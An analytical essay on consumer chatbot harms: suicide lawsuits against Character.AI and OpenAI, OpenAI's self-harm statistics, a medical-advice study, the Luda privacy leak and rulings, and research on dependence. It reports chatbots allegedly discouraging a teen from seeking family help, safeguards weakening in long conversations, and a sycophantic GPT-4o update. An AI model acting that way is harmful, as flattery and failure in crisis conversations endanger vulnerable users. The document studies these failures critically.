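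The most serious allegations concern consumer chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Her complaint alleged that he had become dependent on one of the characters and that the company had failed to protect children. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a case. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, without any court finding about what caused her son's death.

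In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed his plans with him over several months and discouraged him from turning to his family. In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits filed the same month alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides or delusions. These accounts are claims by the parties to the lawsuits, not findings.

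Both sides' accounts of the California case could be partly true. A chatbot might recommend a helpline 100 times and still do harm in the rest of a conversation that lasts for months. In August 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. This was a general statement, not an admission about the case. A test with single messages would miss this weakness. Dinan and colleagues had asked for tests that would look for signs of self-harm "over the course of" a conversation, though few developers can have imagined conversations this long.

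In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. On a set of difficult conversations about self-harm, its newest model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would not give the number of dangerous replies, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. By then, developers were measuring a harm for which no public test had existed in 2021.

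A chatbot can fail to help people with medical questions even when the model can identify the condition on its own. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what they would do. Given the full descriptions directly, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. Some users left out important symptoms, and some ignored correct suggestions.

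The models in that trial are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but the gap is still a reason to be careful about how models are tested. A test that sends a model a complete, well-written question measures its medical knowledge but not the impostor effect, which depends on what a worried person types and what they understand from the reply.

### Private messages in a chatbot's mouth

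Dinan and colleagues had mentioned Luda when they chose not to cover privacy. Kim (2021) reported that Luda had given out names, addresses and bank account numbers in its answers. This leak is easier to explain than most leaks from language models, because Luda was repeating stored messages and nobody had to extract the data.

South Korea's privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab had trained Luda on people's messages without valid consent, a fault that would have existed even if Luda had never revealed a name. The messages came from two of the company's other apps, one of which gave dating advice to people who submitted their conversations. The login terms mentioned "New Service Development", and the regulator ruled that nobody could have understood from those words that their messages would train a chatbot. It also found that Scatter Lab had not removed or encrypted names, phone numbers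 and addresses.

Scatter Lab also released AI models in the ordinary research sense, by posting them on GitHub from October 2019 to January 2021. The files included 1,431 KakaoTalk messages, which revealed 22 first names, 34 locations, and people's gender and relationships. The Future of Privacy Forum lists this among the regulator's findings. The number of messages is tiny compared with 9.4 billion, but Scatter Lab could not recall the copies that others had downloaded.

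In April 2021 the regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations, or roughly 15 cents for each of the 600,000 people whose messages it had used. Some of those people also sued. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that a Seoul court ruled for the users on 12 June 2025, rejecting the company's arguments that the data was sufficiently anonymous and that training the chatbot counted as scientific research. The awards ranged from 100,000 to 400,000 won per person ($73 to about $290). Lee (2025), *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*, reports that Scatter Lab appealed, and Hogan Lovells lists the decision as under appeal.

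Privacy is the only harm in the table on which both a regulator and a court have made findings, but the framework had excluded it. Existing law already covered privacy, so the regulator and the court could act without a theory of chatbot safety. Meta was more careful about privacy with BlenderBot 3. Users agreed not to include personal information, could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data, and knew from the start that Meta might publish what they typed.

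### Dependence and loneliness

Unhealthy reliance on a companion chatbot was one of the most specific harms Dinan and colleagues forecast, but they offered no way to measure it.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. They also assigned them to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. Voice at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence on the chatbot compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Whichever version they used, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day reported more loneliness and dependence and socialised less.

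The random assignment makes the comparison between text and voice fairly trustworthy. Comparisons by time spent are less reliable because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and someone having a lonely month may have talked to it more as a result. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

Surveys reach far more people but have the same difficulty. Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, as 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

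That last finding proves little about whether chatbots cause loneliness, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and that chatbots have no effect on loneliness. If half of the lonely people and a quarter of the others use AI as a friend, 100 of the 300 users (33%) are lonely, compared with 100 of the 700 non-users (14%). Users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, but only because lonely people were more likely to try it. A gap could remain even if chatbots made their users slightly less lonely.

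Cause and effect could also be reversed, or something else, such as an illness or a move to a new city, could lead to both loneliness and chatbot use. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and see whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first, or give a randomly chosen group access and compare it with people who have to wait.

According to 404 Media, about 93% of the young people in the Gallup survey had at least one strong in-person friendship. This suggests that chatbots have not generally replaced friends, but it does not rule out harm to a small group. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is about 1.2 million people, but an ordinary survey would reach few of them.

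Hosted access is supposed to let a company withdraw a model, but users' attachment to the model makes that harder. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, and restored it for paying customers within days because so many people objected. Some preferred how the old model wrote, which is no sign of dependence, but others described losing a friend. A company can still switch off a model like this, but doing so can distress its users, which nobody had to consider when Microsoft shut down Tay.

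### Why naming the harms did not prevent them

By the end of 2021, there was a good list of the ways chatbots might harm their users. The framework, however, was advice to researchers about publishing models and opening small demos. Luda, Character.AI and ChatGPT were consumer products whose makers had no obligation to follow it, and a company that never publishes a model's weights may not think of a weekly update as a release.

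Products also reach enough people for rare harms to matter. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000. A demo with 200 users would have about a 0.2% chance of including such a person, so its developers would almost certainly miss the harm. Among 500 million users, 5,000 people would be harmed. Running the demo more carefully would not solve this problem, but developers could find the harm before it reached so many people by widening access gradually and looking for it at each step.

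Length of use also mattered. The 2021 tests covered one reply at a time, and an average conversation with BlenderBot 3 ended after about a dozen replies. Dependence takes weeks to develop, and the lawsuits describe months of conversation. Researchers in 2021 could hardly have tested for dependence, since few people would have talked for months to a chatbot that kept forgetting what they had said. Once a chatbot existed that people would use for that long, its maker held the records of their conversations.

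Companies also had a reason to ignore the harms. A company may count it as success if people spend five hours a day with its chatbot, whereas a researcher gains nothing if they spend that long with a demo. People liked talking to the updated GPT-4o, which made the update both attractive to OpenAI and harmful.

Better forecasting alone would not have stopped that update, because OpenAI already knew about sycophancy, had staff working on emotional reliance, and had testers who noticed that something was wrong. But it had no rule that the testers' doubts could delay a launch when the metrics looked good. After withdrawing the model, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.
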